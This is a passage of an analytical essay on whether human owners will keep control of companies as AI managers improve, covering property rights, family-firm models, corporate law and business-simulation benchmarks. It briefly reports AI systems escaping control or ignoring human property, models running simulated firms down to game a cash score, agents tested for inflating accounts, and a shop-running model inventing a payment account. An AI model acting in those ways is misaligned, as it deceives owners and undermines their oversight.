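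He also thinks the second assumption fails whether or not the law lets AI systems own property. If they can't, they will find it very difficult to do business. If they can, the systems instructed to seek the best returns will earn them, and AI systems will end up with all the capital. In an invented example, AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and earn 10 percent a year, while people earn 5 percent. If both reinvest everything, AI systems will own half of all capital after about 99 years. But if people could hire equally good AI systems to invest for them, the gap in returns would close, and people wouldn't lose their capital this way.

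Mowshowitz quotes others who doubt that property rights would last even that long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, compares relying on human property law in front of a superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that property rights have not survived changes of this size in the past. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to suppose that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He thinks an AI that escapes control is more realistic, and expects people's own ideas about property to change if AI makes everything abundant. Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) criticizes economists more broadly for assuming that AI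 will change some of the numbers in their models but not their basic structure.

These are mostly short statements of disbelief, and none of the four explains how property law would fail. Markets, at least, may well survive. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that as long as many separate parties trade scarce things, they will use prices and money. But AI systems could use money among themselves without recognising what people own.

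### Giving AI systems a stake in the law

Some writers would protect human property by letting AI systems own property too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in a law review article that people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small deals, and either would lose future deals if it attacked.

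This makes possible the leakage that Millidge fears. In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that it depends on whether people remain better than AI systems at producing something, or at least have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less to produce it than AI systems would.

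Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, wants a defence that works even if human labour becomes worthless. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, according to Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.) He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion without federal property. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that if a state could lose everything, nobody would trust property rights, and the economy would collapse. He cites Soviet Russia, where the government nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, then gave up the policy. On this argument, AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, because each would fear being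 the next victim.

Assadi says this would fail if a single AI system were so much more powerful than everyone else that it had no one to fear, or if AI systems could coordinate so perfectly that they didn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. AI systems might also agree to respect only one another's property, which Mowshowitz thinks is likely if people aren't losing their wealth fast enough. Assadi thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful, separate society of AI systems meets human society suddenly, and compares this to the British conquest of Tasmania. He expects a gradual mixing instead, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent.

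The British peers are a problem for his argument. Parliament taxed the largest estates at up to 80 percent, and other people's property stayed secure enough for the economy to keep growing. Evidently, a government can tax one group heavily, under rules that everyone can see in advance, without making other owners fear for their property. A government that answered mainly to AI systems could do the same to human owners, for example by taxing all land based on what a data centre operator would pay for it. The furniture family might then have to sell its factory site to pay the tax, although nobody had broken the law.

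## The case that owners will keep people in charge

AI managers can take over firms only if owners hire them, and many owners may prefer not to. A family may enjoy running its company more than the extra profit an AI manager would bring. The law requires human directors, chief executives may be hard to remove, and workers may refuse to take orders from software. Any of these could keep people in the top jobs, though it is less clear that those people would still make the decisions.

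### What a founder gives up by hiring a professional

*Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) models a founder who owns a whole company and is ready to retire. He can leave the job to his heir or hire a professional, who in the model would run the company better. He also decides how many of his shares to sell to the public.

Control can bring two kinds of private benefit. A founder may enjoy seeing his child run the company that bears the family name, which takes no money out of the company. This benefit is the company's "amenity potential". Whoever is in charge can also divert money from the shareholders, for example by paying himself too much or by having the company trade on bad terms with another business he owns. The law limits this diversion far better in some countries than in others.

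If the founder keeps management in the family, he gets the company's value under his heir plus the amenity potential, meaning the non-financial benefits of family control. This is true however well the law protects shareholders. Investors pay less for shares if managers can divert the company's money, but the family offsets that loss by keeping the diverted money. If the founder hires a professional, he loses the amenity potential, and the professional gains the opportunity to divert money. The founder can monitor the professional, but at the founder's own expense. Small shareholders won't help, because each would pay the full cost of monitoring and get a tiny part of the benefit.

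Where the law protects shareholders well, the founder hires a professional and sells all his shares. Where it protects them moderately, he hires a professional but keeps a large block, which gives him a reason to go on monitoring. Where it protects them badly, he leaves the company to his heir. In the moderate case, hiring is worth

v − c − (k/2)(φ − c/v)²

to him. Here v is the company's value under the professional, c is the least the professional would accept, φ is the largest fraction of v that the law lets a manager divert, and k is the difficulty of monitoring.

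Suppose the furniture company is worth 100 under the daughter and 130 under a professional who wants at least 5, and her father, the sole owner, values control at 8. Giving his daughter the job is then worth 108 to him. If φ is 20 percent and k is 400 (both invented figures), hiring the professional is worth about 120, so he does that and keeps about half the shares. He would still hire the professional until φ reached about 33 percent, or about 47 percent if the professional could make the company worth 150. But if he valued control at more than 25, he would never hire the professional who makes it worth 130, however good the law.

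An AI manager might be easier to monitor than a person, since it could keep a full record of its decisions. But it might be harder to monitor if its owners can't follow its reasons. If it were as good as the first professional but ten times as hard to monitor, hiring it would be worth only about 106 to the founder, so he would give the job to his daughter.

A founder who won't hire a better manager might still sell to one. Burkart and colleagues assume that the professional has no money of his own. To buy the company, he would have to raise the price from investors, who would pay only 104, the 80 percent of its value that he can't divert. The founder wants at least 108. A supplier of AI managers may well have the money. At a running cost of 5, it could pay the founder anything between 108 and 125 and still profit. Burkart and colleagues leave such buyers out of the model because the founder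 would simply sell to them.

Some families would refuse to sell at any likely price. Burkart and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American families often keep control of media and sports companies, whereas professionals often run technical businesses such as utilities in Western Europe. *Family Control of Firms and Industries* reports a similar pattern in a large sample of American corporations, with families more likely to keep control where its non-financial benefits (its "amenity potential") are high and where some shares carry more votes than others. If owners treat AI managers the same way, electricity companies will adopt them long before football clubs do.

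### Paying the family to step aside

In the earlier example, the family with 40 percent of the furniture company's shares loses 2 by delegating, because it gains 6 but gives up control worth 8. The other shareholders gain 9. Both sides would be better off if the other shareholders paid the family between 2 and 9 to give up control, but several things could prevent this deal.

One reason owners might keep people in charge is that nobody wants to pay for the switch to AI managers. Suppose 600 people each own 0.1 percent of a company, and the switch would raise its value by $15 million. Each would gain $15,000 whether or not they helped pay for it, so most would wait for the others.

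The company could pay the family instead, so that every shareholder contributes. The family would then bear 40 percent of its own payment, so it would need at least 3.3 from the company to come out 2 ahead. The others would agree to anything up to 15. In Delaware, this would probably count as a transaction with a controlling stockholder, which the other stockholders can challenge in court. Under the Delaware Code, such a deal is safe from claims that the family or the directors breached their duties if it meets one of three conditions:

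- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and to refuse, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- When the company submits the deal to its stockholders, the terms make it conditional on approval by the disinterested ones, and a majority of the votes they cast, freely and with the facts before them, favour it.
- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

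A vote would solve the problem of the 600 shareholders, since a majority could commit them all. The law makes the bargain slower and more expensive but doesn't forbid it.

The price is harder to settle, because only the family knows how much it values control, and it has reason to exaggerate. Suppose the other shareholders think the family is equally likely to value control at 8 or 14. If the company offers 3.4, only a family that values control at 8 will accept, and the others will then keep about 7 of their 9. If it offers 13.4, the family will accept in either case, but the others will keep only about 1. The low offer is better for them on average, but a family that values control at 14 will turn it down, even though both sides would have gained from a deal at 13.4.

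The family could also take the money and then change its mind, since it would still have 40 percent of the votes and could put the daughter back in charge the following year. The other owners might ask it to give up its votes as part of the deal, but then the AI manager would answer to 600 people who have little reason to check on it. In Burkart and colleagues' model, the founder keeps a large block of shares because somebody has to monitor the manager.

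An outsider could try to buy every share. Under the AI manager, the company would be worth 115 after the fee and the agency loss. The family would want at least 48 for its 40 percent, since it would give up shares worth 40 and control worth 8. If the buyer had to pay everyone the same price per share, the whole company would cost 120, and the deal would fail. It would work if the buyer could pay the family more per share than the others.

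None of this matters if the AI manager is good enough for the family to delegate without payment. The family might also be able to keep much of what it enjoys. Suppose 5 of the 8 comes from the daughter's title, her office and her place in local society, and only 3 from making the decisions. She could keep the title and let the AI system run the company, in which case the family would give up 3 and gain 6.

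### A human director on every board

An owner who wanted no people in management would still need at least one person on the board, because the Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. An AI system couldn't join a board committee either, because committees consist of directors.

The rules for officers, such as the chief executive, are looser. The by-laws or the board determine how officers are chosen, and the section on officers doesn't mention natural persons. Since an AI system isn't a legal person, a board would probably buy its services under a contract, or give the title of chief executive to an employee who carried out the AI's decisions. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* stresses that the power to manage the company belongs to the board, not the stockholders, so the furniture family would have to elect directors willing to hire an AI manager.

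Directors would remain responsible for what an AI manager did. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom they chose with reasonable care and reasonably believed to be competent in the subject. The law refers to the expert as a "person", so it isn't obvious that a director could rely on an AI system's advice in the same way. A careful director would want to know how the company chose the system, what it was good at, and who was checking it.

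British law allows a little more but still requires a human director. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs at least one director who is an individual, and other companies can be directors alongside them. A firm that supplied AI managers could therefore sit on the furniture company's board with one person. If that person died or resigned, the government could order the company to appoint another, and Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?* explains that ignoring the order is a criminal offence. A stricter rule, *Companies Act 2006, Section 156A*, lets only natural persons become directors. Its start had been delayed several times when the law firm Browne Jacobson wrote *Prohibition on corporate directors*, apparently around 2018.

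Smaller businesses can operate without a board. According to Justia's *2017 Delaware Code* (2017), the stockholders of a close corporation, a type of company with few owners, can run it themselves, but they then take on directors' liabilities. A limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board either. Its owners can write most of its rules, and another company can be its manager. A family that wanted as little human management as possible would probably choose an LLC and make the AI supplier its manager, but someone would still own the supplier and answer for it.

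These rules require a person to hold office, but they don't require that person to make the decisions. A Delaware board can have a single member, who could approve whatever the AI manager proposed. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the daughter had formal authority over every decision but settled only a tenth of them. Liability may do more to keep people in charge than the signature requirement does. A director who could lose her own money over a decision she didn't understand might refuse to sign it, or ask for higher pay and insurance. That would make an AI manager more expensive, though probably not by enough to outweigh a large gain in profits.

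### What boards do with AI so far

Boards are already using AI, mostly for paperwork. *Bots in the boardroom*, a Fortune article (Birchall, 2026), reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before important meetings. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes.

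One chief executive has an AI system play an activist investor, and a director at another company has one argue against every proposed acquisition. McEnteggart said that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49 percent of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, but its chief executive, Pippa Begg, thinks that giving an AI system a vote would be "a dangerous leap".

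In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board with voting rights. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment is illegal, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, knows of other boards that have given an AI system a seat and a vote, but calls this very uncommon.

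This suggests that the legal rules hold back open appointments, but they don't affect a director who asks an AI system what to think before the meeting and votes accordingly. Freebairn worries that directors will rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand, and that boards will slip into a new kind of groupthink.

### Chief executives with AI advisers

In a company with many small shareholders, the decision to replace a human chief executive with an AI manager would fall to the board. Replacing her may become harder as she starts to use AI herself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a chief executive who finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she can't, she can ask the board for help, but the board will then realise that she isn't very good. In the model, a chief executive who fails to assess one deal has on average a one in three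 chance of being able to assess the next. A new one would have an even chance, so a board that puts the shareholders first will want to replace the current chief executive.

She knows this, so she may hide the problem. Let h be the chance that the board can solve it, w her bonus if the deal succeeds, b what keeping her job is worth to her, and p the chance that the board will fire her if she asks. She asks for help if

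h·w + (1 − p)·b ≥ b.

Shareholders therefore have to limit p by choosing directors who are friendlier to the chief executive than they would otherwise like. A friendly board will sometimes keep a chief executive it ought to replace, but with a less friendly board, the shareholders would not hear about the problem at all.

Now suppose that she can ask an AI system in private, and that it has a chance a of solving the problem. She asks the board only if

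h·w + (1 − p)·b ≥ a·w + b,

which means that p can be no higher than (h − a)·w/b. The better the AI system, the friendlier the board has to be. Ferreira describes a typical case in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance research network. A chief executive who is considering an acquisition might once have gone to the directors early to talk through the risks. With AI tools to produce summaries and scenarios, she may feel less need to, and the directors then see less of how she makes the decision.

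AI can also improve her own judgement. This makes it cheaper to motivate her, so the shareholders cut her bonus. But a smaller bonus gives her less reason to risk her job by asking for help, so the board has to become friendlier again. The table applies Ferreira and Li's formulas to the values they use for their charts, which are illustrative, not estimated. The 70 percent in the last row is invented.

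| Use of AI | Bonus, as a share of a successful deal | Chance that the board will fire her if she asks for help | Chance that she loses her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| AI solves 20 percent of the problems she can't | 3.3 percent | 28 percent | 14 percent |
| AI also makes her own knowledge go 1.5 times as far | 2.7 percent | 23 percent | 8 percent |
| AI also raises the board's success rate from 60 to 70 percent | 2.7 percent | 28 percent | 9 percent |

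The chief executive is no better off in any of these cases, because her lower pay cancels out her greater security. Shareholders lose when AI mainly replaces the board's advice and gain when it mainly makes the chief executive more capable.

Giving AI to the board helps only a little. If it makes directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and the board can be somewhat tougher on her. To fully offset AI's effect on the chief executive, it would have to improve the directors much more than it improves her. Ferreira thinks this unlikely, since chief executives use AI daily and most independent directors work part-time. In the model, boards also gain nothing from using AI to look for problems the chief executive hasn't told them about, because the shareholders have already arranged things so that she prefers to tell them.

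Ferreira and Li's model is more useful for understanding the next few years than for predicting whether owners will hire AI managers. They assume that only a person can do a chief executive's whole job and that the board gives better advice than the AI system. Both assumptions fail if AI managers become better than people. In the model, a chief executive whose AI system gives better advice than the board never asks the board for help. Ferreira and Li also consider an AI system that can find deals without her. Once it is good enough, the shareholders stop paying her a bonus and stop monitoring her. She keeps her job and its private benefits, but the company no longer depends on her.

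A chief executive could keep her job because her AI adviser is so good, even as it makes more and more of her decisions. A large shareholder or a buyer of the company might see no point in paying for both, but neither could easily tell from outside how much of the work was hers.

### A human face

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in November 2025 that it would be shameful "if OpenAI is not the first big company run by an AI CEO". In The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, the management scholars Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra report that he saw people as the main difficulty, because workers might not accept an AI system with the power to hire and fire them. He could therefore imagine staying on as the public face of an otherwise largely automated company.

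Butler and Spoelstra compare Altman's company to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine from 1770 with a human player hidden inside. The company would be the reverse, a human figure with a machine inside. They object that people want empathy and ethical judgement from a leader, and that an AI system could only imitate these. They may be right about what people want. A few companies have announced AI chief executives, but Butler and Spoelstra think these are probably publicity stunts.

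Workers' objections could lead owners to keep a person in charge. Suppose skilled furniture makers would leave a company run openly by software, and that losing them would cost it 10. The net gain from the AI manager would fall from 15 to 5, and a sole owner who valued control at 8 would choose a human manager. But if the owner could keep the workers by paying someone 1 to be the AI's human face, the gain would be 14, and the AI manager would get the job. A person would then be nominally in charge but would have little to decide. The arrangement would depend on workers not finding out, or not minding if they did.

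Employees might not mind having an AI manager. In the 1980s, staff at Mrs. Fields let software tell them when to mix the dough, though a human chief executive was still above it. Employees may care more about how an AI system treats them than about whether a person sits above it. They would probably object most to being dismissed by one, because people want somebody they can argue with.

### Moving up into management

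On a more hopeful view, people will stay in charge by managing AI systems, much as promoted workers now manage other people. Jason Crawford, who writes the Roots of Progress newsletter, argues that people can "step up into management" as AI takes over their present work. A writer, for example, might become something like an editor. Crawford also expects AI to let many more people start businesses. One reader summarizing the case said that running a company would become easier, because a chief executive with AI workers wouldn't have to recruit or motivate anybody.

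Other readers were less sure. A software engineer who had tried to build a business this way found that AI sped up the practical work but didn't help him or her find an opportunity. An insight about what customers want loses value as more people learn of it, and everyone can ask the same AI system. Another reader noted that the new managers would all be paying the owners of the AI systems, and expected the money to accumulate with those owners.

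A third reader thought that even being a chief executive would take little effort. You would tell your AI agent to earn you an income, choose between a steady income and the highest possible one, and leave the rest to it. The reader compared this to a 401(k), an American retirement savings account. In that arrangement the person is the owner and the AI is the manager, and most people with a 401(k) don't think of themselves as managing anything. If the reader is right, people would move up into management for a while and then leave it.

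Another reader suggested that people might keep part of the job because someone still has to decide what the work is for. AI systems so far do what they are asked and don't pursue goals outside those tasks. The furniture family could tell its AI manager to keep the workshop in the same town and go on making chairs by hand, even if this earned less. The family would then need a way to check whether the manager was doing so.

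## Whether AI managers are better than human ones so far

The furniture family example assumes that the company would be worth 130 under an AI manager and 100 under the daughter. If no AI system can yet manage better than she does, the family has nothing to decide. Researchers have tested AI managers by putting language models in charge of simulated companies, and a few firms have let models run real shops. Most of these tests have no human doing the same job for comparison, so they can show that one model manages better than another but not whether either would manage better than the daughter.

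### A start-up with a million dollars

CEO-Bench, a test that Princeton University researchers released in June 2026, has a model run a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. The model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and customer support, and negotiates with large customers. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company holds at the end. The run ends in bankruptcy if the balance ever falls below zero.

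A simulated customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for the price, and reconsiders at each billing date. The model can't see how satisfied customers are, so it must infer this from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. It pays costs at once but may wait weeks for the revenue. Rivals keep raising the quality that customers expect, partly by copying. When a rival catches up, customers' expectations can rise by 20 to 50 percent of all the general improvements NovaMind has made. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy, so a good manager should target particular groups. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spent 88 percent of its development money this way, while Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three of its runs, spent 11 percent.

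The researchers also wrote a simple program that follows fixed rules without using a language model. Three models beat it in June, but none did in the revised results the researchers published in July.

| Manager | Best run, June results | Best run, July results | Bankruptcies, July results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | none in its one run |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 runs |
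| GPT-5.6 Sol | no figure | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 runs |

The program's score stayed the same, which suggests that the revision affected something the program does not use, perhaps the software through which the models act or a part of the market such as negotiation with large customers. The June figures also had problems. According to The Decoder, one Fable 5 run ended early because the model refused to continue, and in the other two the older Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests.

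The program is a poor stand-in for an ordinary human manager. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same 500 days and kept the best one. It also advertised wherever the simulator's table showed the best returns, while the models had to work that out from sales records. The best version charged mid-range prices, picked one group of customers and spent heavily on them. The models could have done the same and earned more than they did, so their scores do show poor judgement. But we can't tell how a person would have done, because the published results include no human player. The researchers roughly estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the program made.

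Reporting each model's best run favors models that take large risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, around day 190. Its average is about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but its best one ended with $365,346 of the original $1 million. An owner gets a single run, so the chance of a bad one would matter a good deal.

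The scoring counts only the cash on the last day, so it also rewards a model for running the company down as the end approaches, which most owners would hate. In its best run, Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers about halfway through. The furniture family wants a company that will still be selling furniture in ten years, so a manager who ran it down for cash would fail them even with a record profit.

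### Eight companies in one market

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), AI models compete by each running one of eight identical companies, which start with $500,000 and sell to the same customers for 500 simulated days. Every week, each model can change its company's prices, inventory, marketing, research and capacity, and bid for large orders, but it can't see its rivals' books. Customers compare all the offers, so a company that cuts its price takes sales from the rest. The score is the company's final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus its starting value.

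A model might do well because it had weak rivals or lucky events. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues ran the market with the original line-up and then with eight others, each replacing a different model with a rule-based company and leaving everything else the same. They ran each line-up with three sets of random events, which gave 27 markets and 24 results for each manager.

| Manager | Average score | Share of runs ending in bankruptcy |
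|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 percent |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 percent |
| Rule-based company | −$47,300 | 0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 4.2 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 12.5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 12.5 percent |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 37.5 percent |

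Three models made money on average, and five did worse than the rule-based company. Astra's gain was about 23 percent of its starting cash over about 16 months. Qwen's small profit is less certain, because its average changed sign when Yan and colleagues repeated some of the runs. Across all managers, 145 of the 216 results were losses and 16 were bankruptcies, so many companies lost money without going bankrupt. Yan and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude models in CEO-Bench. Their rule-based company may also not be the best possible one, because they chose it in markets with nine companies instead of eight.

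The substitutions also show how each manager affected its rivals. Compared with the rule-based company in the same position, Sol earned about $132,000 more, while its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less. Astra earned about $116,000 more, and its rivals together earned $350,000 more, mostly because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. The owner of one company would earn a similar amount with either model. An index fund that held all eight companies would do much better with Astra, which raised their combined result by $467,000, while Sol lowered it by $90,000. These averages come from only three sets of random events, and in one of them Sol raised the combined result.

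Yan and colleagues compare the models with fixed policies, not people. Their method would suit a human comparison well, since a person could take the place of the rule-based company.

### A test with human players

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) included human participants. Its simulation, EnterpriseArena, covers only the job of chief financial officer at a consumer lending company. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and the simulation runs for 132 months, through good times and a recession.

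Each month the manager can do one of three things: close the books, try to raise money, or nothing. Closing the books means having staff reconcile the accounts, which is the only way to learn the company's true position, but it uses up a month that could have gone into fundraising. New money takes one to six months to arrive. Investors and lenders also become less willing as the economy weakens. If the cash balance goes below zero, the company fails and the score is zero. Otherwise the score is

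5 × revenue over the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 for each request for information.

This is closer to what an owner wants than CEO-Bench's final cash, because a company with no customers would have no revenue to multiply.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models in a 132-month simulation and report that 16 percent of the runs survived to the end, though the survival rates they list for each model average 19 percent. Five of the models never survived. The best was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that survived 80 percent of its runs and scored $78.8 million on average, far ahead of a version of Qwen more than 40 times its size. Two finance professionals, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, also played the simulation. Neither ever ran out of money, and they scored an average of $152.2 million.

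The professionals closed the books in 94 percent of months and tried to raise money in only 3 percent. Three-quarters of those attempts succeeded, against a quarter of Qwen3.5-9B's, and they raised more than twice as much in total. The professionals built up cash in the first 20 months, while money was easy to raise, and so survived the downturn. Most models still had roughly their original $15 million when conditions worsened, and most failures came between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position once, at the start, and then did nothing in 99 percent of months until the cash ran out. The large Qwen model repeatedly requested forecasts but never closed the books, and put off raising money until it had almost none left.

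This is good evidence that these models were worse than experienced people, although there were only two human players. They may also have had an advantage, because two experts with the same years of experience checked the simulator's accounts before the test. If these were the same two people, they already knew how the simulated company behaved. More importantly, the models date from March 2026 or earlier, and Han and colleagues tested none of the models that lead CEO-Bench and CEO Arena. The professionals' lead may have shrunk or disappeared since then.

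Other researchers have not yet made the comparison. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which describes a separate test also called CEO-Bench, proposes using business students or working executives as human players in future work.

### How fast the scores have moved

New models have done much better than the ones just before them. In CEO-Bench's July results, Claude Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million, and Fable 5's with $12.6 million. GPT-5.5 finished with about $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with about $11 million. In CEO Arena, OpenAI's two models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, never went bankrupt in their 48 combined results.

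These figures don't support a trend line, though. The July revision cut GPT-5.5's best result from $21.3 million to $33,000, a bigger change than the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Luck also matters a lot, because each model had three runs and only the best was reported. Astra's lead over Sol in CEO Arena is about $18,500, far smaller than Sol's lead over the next model.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. Six AI agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days, negotiating with one another and each trying to earn as much as possible. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Sonnet 5.5's predecessor, Sonnet 5, came second to last in CEO Arena. The two tests differ too much to show how large the improvement was, but it would be unwise to judge Anthropic's current models by the CEO Arena result.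 Sugiura and colleagues also tested whether agents under pressure to meet targets would inflate their accounts.

The results make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot keep a simulated company solvent. Most models in EnterpriseArena failed to do this. The best models in CEO Arena managed it, though most of the models there lost money.

### Real shops

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic reported that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts when customers pressed for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made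 up. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the model to run the shop.

In a later phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and a second AI agent as its chief executive, and opened shops in other cities. It reported that loss-making weeks became rare, although staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in reporting good results, but it had little reason to invent the failures. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal also persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away most of its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

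Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench 2, in which Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year across five runs. The Princeton researchers distrust the original Vending-Bench because another language model plays the supplier and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. The model's makers would learn more from a real business with real suppliers, and Andon Labs has since opened a shop, and a café in Stockholm, with AI agents as managers. Even a profitable café would at first be weak evidence of the agent's skill, since its location, its novelty and the people making the coffee could all explain the profit.

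Skyfall AI has announced that it will buy a company for an AI system to run. An established company would be a much better test than a new café, because its accounts show how it did under human managers. An owner would need to see the profits before and after the purchase, and a record of the decisions that people still made. It would also help to know how Skyfall chose the company, since a badly run firm is easy to improve and Skyfall has an interest in a good result. The Chinese games company NetDragon made an AI called Tang Yu chief executive of a subsidiary, and the drinks company Dictador gave the same title to a robot called Mika. Both appointments were probably publicity stunts of the kind that Butler and Spoelstra describe.

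### What a large firm would add

The simulations leave out much of a chief executive's work. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, because the researchers found no reliable way to judge a new product idea, and it omits compliance, security and fundraising. Han and colleagues note that a real finance chief works under a board and alongside department heads, and that their simulation has no extreme events, such as years when nobody will lend. The furniture family's AI manager would have to do work these simulations don't test, such as judging whether anybody wants a folding bookcase and getting the workshop to make it well.

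Because the simulated companies are simpler than real ones, an owner can learn more from a model's failures in them than from its successes. A model that stops watching its cash in a company with three possible actions a month would probably also neglect it in a real one, but a model that does well might have learned habits that work only in the simulator. Some failures may also come from the software around the model, which an owner would be relying on too. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and earned less when they worked through Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own programming tools, perhaps because those tools come with instructions meant for writing software.

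A start-up is also far more sensitive to its manager than a large, settled company, whose customers, staff and routines would keep it running for a while under almost anyone. An AI manager would therefore have less room to improve a large company, and the company's owners might need years to notice a bad manager. No simulation so far could detect a gain as small as the 0.016 percent that Gabaix and Landier estimated for a large firm, because the same model can end one run with $11 million and go bankrupt in the next.

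For the furniture family, a small chance of ruin would cancel a large gain. Keep the sole owner's earlier figures, with 15 for the fee and agency loss together, but suppose that the AI manager would bankrupt the company with probability p, leaving nothing. The owner delegates if

130 × (1 − p) − 15 > 100 + 8,

so p must be below about 5.4 percent. Fable 5, which went bankrupt in one of its three July runs in CEO-Bench, is nowhere near showing that. Astra had no bankruptcies in its 24 results in CEO Arena, which sounds reassuring. But a manager with a 5.4 percent risk would get through 24 independent runs unharmed about a quarter of the time, and Astra's runs were not independent, since they shared three sets of random events.

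The family could collect better evidence itself. For a year, before the daughter made each decision, the AI system could write down what it would do, and the family could compare its choices with hers without giving up any control. This would catch gross mistakes, such as an order for more timber than the company could pay for, but it wouldn't show how customers would have responded to prices the company never charged. To find that out, the family would have to let the system set some real prices, perhaps for one line of chairs.

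## How much profit owners give up to stay in charge

Even if the AI system prices and plans the line of chairs better than the daughter does in the trial, the family may still prefer to keep her in charge. In the running example, a family with 40 percent of the shares does so because it values control at 8 in a company worth 100, but the 8 is invented. To find real figures, economists have paid volunteers to play games in which keeping control costs money. They have also tracked what happens to a company's profits when a family gives the top job to a relative.

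### Keeping the last word in a card game

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a game with real payments. In total, 504 people played some version of it, most of them students in Zurich. One player, the principal, has the role of an owner, and the other is the agent. They see 36 cards on a screen, one of them face up, which pays each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the principal's best card and pays her 40 points, another is the agent's best card and pays him 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player can buy a chance of learning what every card is worth. A 50 percent chance costs 6.25 points, and certainty costs 25. The player without authority then recommends a card, and the player with authority picks one.

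Before anyone searches, the principal can give the agent the right to pick a card, and she can't take it back in that round. Having the right gives the agent more reason to search, so she can spend less on searching herself. But if he finds his own favourite card, he will pick it. She therefore does better to keep the right if his favourite pays her 20 points, and to give it away if it pays her 35.

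| Agent's favourite pays the principal | Principal's favourite pays the agent | Better choice for the principal | How often principals delegated | Principal's average earnings if she kept authority | Principal's average earnings if she delegated |
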